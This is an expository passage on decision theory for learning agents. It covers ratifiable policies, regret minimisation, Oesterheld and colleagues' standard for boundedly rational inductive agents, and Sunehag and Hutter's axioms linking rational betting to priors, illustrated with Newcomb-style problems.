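A ratifiable policy can do much worse than the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where p is the probability that the agent takes the first. The reward for the second action is −100 × (p − ½)², and the reward for the first is always 1 higher. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an average reward of about 0.50. But the first action is better whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives a reward of −100 × ¼ + 1 = −24. A learner that meets the two conditions can't settle on the best policy in this environment.

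Without enough exploration, the learner may never find out that an action it has abandoned is better. It could then settle on any policy that always takes the same action, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It still couldn't settle on p = 0.505 here, because that policy keeps taking both actions and one of them yields more.

If payoffs change only gradually with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent survives only if they go to different cities. Choosing each city with probability one half is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always picks the city with the higher estimated payoff, except in increasingly rare experiments, never chooses the two with equal probability, so its policy never settles.

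Other learners choose actions at random, giving higher probability to those that look better. For a common type of such learner, Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. When the learner's policy is close to this one, its observations push it further away, so it almost surely never settles on a policy.

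Several policies of very different quality may also be ratifiable. Suppose two players follow the same policy and get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. If a learner favours *b*, its occasional experiments with *a* will yield almost nothing. A learner's starting estimates and early luck can therefore determine which policy it ends up with, much as a prior would.

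### Judging hypotheses by their promises

Minimising regret can fail in the same way if we measure regret against the action that would have paid more under the agent's own policy. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) illustrate this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* with a form of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays ¼ + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. The average payoff rises from ¼ at p = 0 to ¾ at p = 1, but the regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises it chooses p = 0 and earns as little as possible. Measuring regret against the best *policy* would favour p = 1, so a programmer who wants to minimise regret must also decide what to compare the program with.

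Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that makes no use of what untaken actions would have paid. An agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are rules that recommend an option in each problem and promise a reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements:

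- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in those tests minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

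The agent may thus ignore an attractive promise only if similar promises from the same source have proved false.

They apply this to a problem called the adversarial offer. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. With payoffs in units of $2,000, this is the earlier choice between two boxes, except that the contents of the opaque box now depend on the player. No deterministic agent can both know what each option is worth and take the better one, because whichever option it takes, the other pays more.

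The new standard still determines what a deterministic agent should do. Following the hypothesis "take the certain option and expect ½" always earns ½, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimates must be at least ½. Because it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least ½ on average. It gets nothing whenever it takes the other option, so it must take the certain option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

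The promises are essential because an agent that compares hypotheses only by their test results can misjudge them. For example, suppose the agent picks a number in each round and receives that number as its reward. If it tests "pick the largest" only when all the numbers are small, and a worse rule only when some are large, the worse rule will look better. Comparing each rule's reward with what that rule promised in the same round avoids this mistake.

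### Guarantees for an endless series

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one as an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits overestimation.

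If a program can list the hypotheses and each runs within a given time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than they do. But it can't be as fast as they are, by another diagonal argument. If it were, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it. For the same reason, if the list contains every computable hypothesis, no program can meet the standard. (Both results assume that the agent often has a real choice and an estimate below 1.)

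Two theorems give lower bounds on these agents' rewards. If an agent can easily identify an option that always yields at least a certain reward when taken, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If an option's rewards are random, or look random given the agent's computing power, the agent learns to do at least as well as the option's average reward. For example, an agent that can't predict distant binary digits of π learns to value a bet that pays such a digit at ½.

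The theory gives much less guidance when two of these agents play each other. They can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. They can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each aims only at the current round's reward. But like Tennenholtz's theorem, the theory does not determine how to divide the $10 in the bargaining game.

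Oesterheld and colleagues don't require agents to choose at random. They consider it odd for a theory of rationality to depend on whether private random numbers happen to be available. But an agent that has such numbers can earn more in the adversarial offer by using them. A program that takes the second option with probability ¼ averages ¾ × $1,000 + ¼ × ¾ × $2,000 = $1,125, which is more than the certain $1,000. The standard even rules this program out if the list includes the hypothesis "take the second option and expect $1,400". That option pays $1,500 on average against this program, so the hypothesis's estimate isn't too high, and the agent would have to raise its own estimates above what it earns.

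The standard has no prior, but Oesterheld and colleagues compare its list of hypotheses to the set of possibilities given weight in a prior. The allowances also matter in any finite time. In their example, hypothesis number i gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises ½ and always delivers it, while hypothesis 10 promises 1 and would always deliver it. Hypothesis 10 can't win the auction until its allowances add up to more than ½, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. If the two hypotheses swapped places on the list, the better one would win almost at once. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the requirements and shortens the wait to under 700 rounds, but it allows more overestimation.

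All of these guarantees concern only the long run, so an agent that meets the standard may do anything in its first million problems. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend a fixed amount of computing on any problem it might meet. Russell and Subramanian's standard applies to a single problem, but the designer must still find the best program.

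### Do rational preferences imply a prior?

There is an old argument that a rational agent has probabilities whether or not anyone gave it a prior. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of it using bets. A bet lists what the agent gains or loses for each possible outcome, and their axioms for a rational agent are:

1. The agent finds every bet acceptable, rejectable or both.
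2. A bet is acceptable exactly when the opposite bet, with gains and losses exchanged, is rejectable.
3. Adding acceptable bets together, or multiplying their stakes, gives another acceptable bet.
4. A bet that can't lose is acceptable, and a bet that is certain to lose is not.

An agent that meets these axioms behaves as if it had exactly one probability for each outcome. It accepts every bet with a positive expected value under those probabilities and rejects every bet with a negative one. We can find these probabilities by varying the price of a bet. If the agent will pay at most $1,200 for a ticket that pays $2,000 if the opaque box is full, its probability for a full box is 0.6.

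The worst-case agent violates these axioms. Suppose one bet pays $1,010 if the opaque box is full and loses $990 if it is empty, and another does the reverse. The agent refuses each bet on its own, since each might lose $990, but the two together pay $20 whatever is in the box. This is a real objection to worst-case reasoning only when the agent has to judge the bets separately, because an agent that knew both were on offer would take the pair.

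The first axiom is also demanding because it requires an opinion on every possible bet. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. Someone choosing between two equally good pizza companies only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time. Likewise, if a program takes the opaque box for its expected payoff, we can infer only that it assigns the $2,000 a probability of at least ½.

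Four years later, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) weakened the second axiom in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, allowing an agent to accept both sides of a bet. The theorem then gives a set of probability distributions, and the agent accepts a bet if it looks favourable under any one of them. Reversing the roles of accepting and rejecting gives a cautious agent, which accepts a bet only if it looks favourable under all of them. The cautious rule is close to the infra-Bayesian rule for a single hypothesis. So the argument that rational preferences imply a single prior depends heavily on the second axiom.

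They weaken it because an agent often has to accept a bet to learn how it would have turned out, so an optimist gathers useful information. With the original two boxes, an optimist who thinks the probability of the $2,000 could be anything up to 1 takes the opaque one. The worst-case agent takes the transparent box, and the regret minimiser tosses a coin.

Optimistic agents have better long-run guarantees than ordinary Bayesian agents in some classes of environments, but they may take disastrous actions. Sunehag and Hutter suggest first ruling out every action that would be disastrous in some environment the agent considers possible, and then being optimistic about the rest. This fails in an example of Hutter's where one of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest. The agent doesn't know which is which, so the rule excludes both.

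The argument from axioms also doesn't cover every environment that reads code. In the 2011 paper, the outcome can depend on the agent's action, and the agent then has separate probabilities for each action. But the outcome of an action can't depend on how likely the agent's program was to take it, as it does in the adversarial offer. A programmer can get around this by treating the choice of program as the action, and the axioms then imply probabilities for what would happen after installing each program. However, the axioms don't determine what those probabilities should be, so they can't settle the earlier disagreement over how likely Scenario 2 is.
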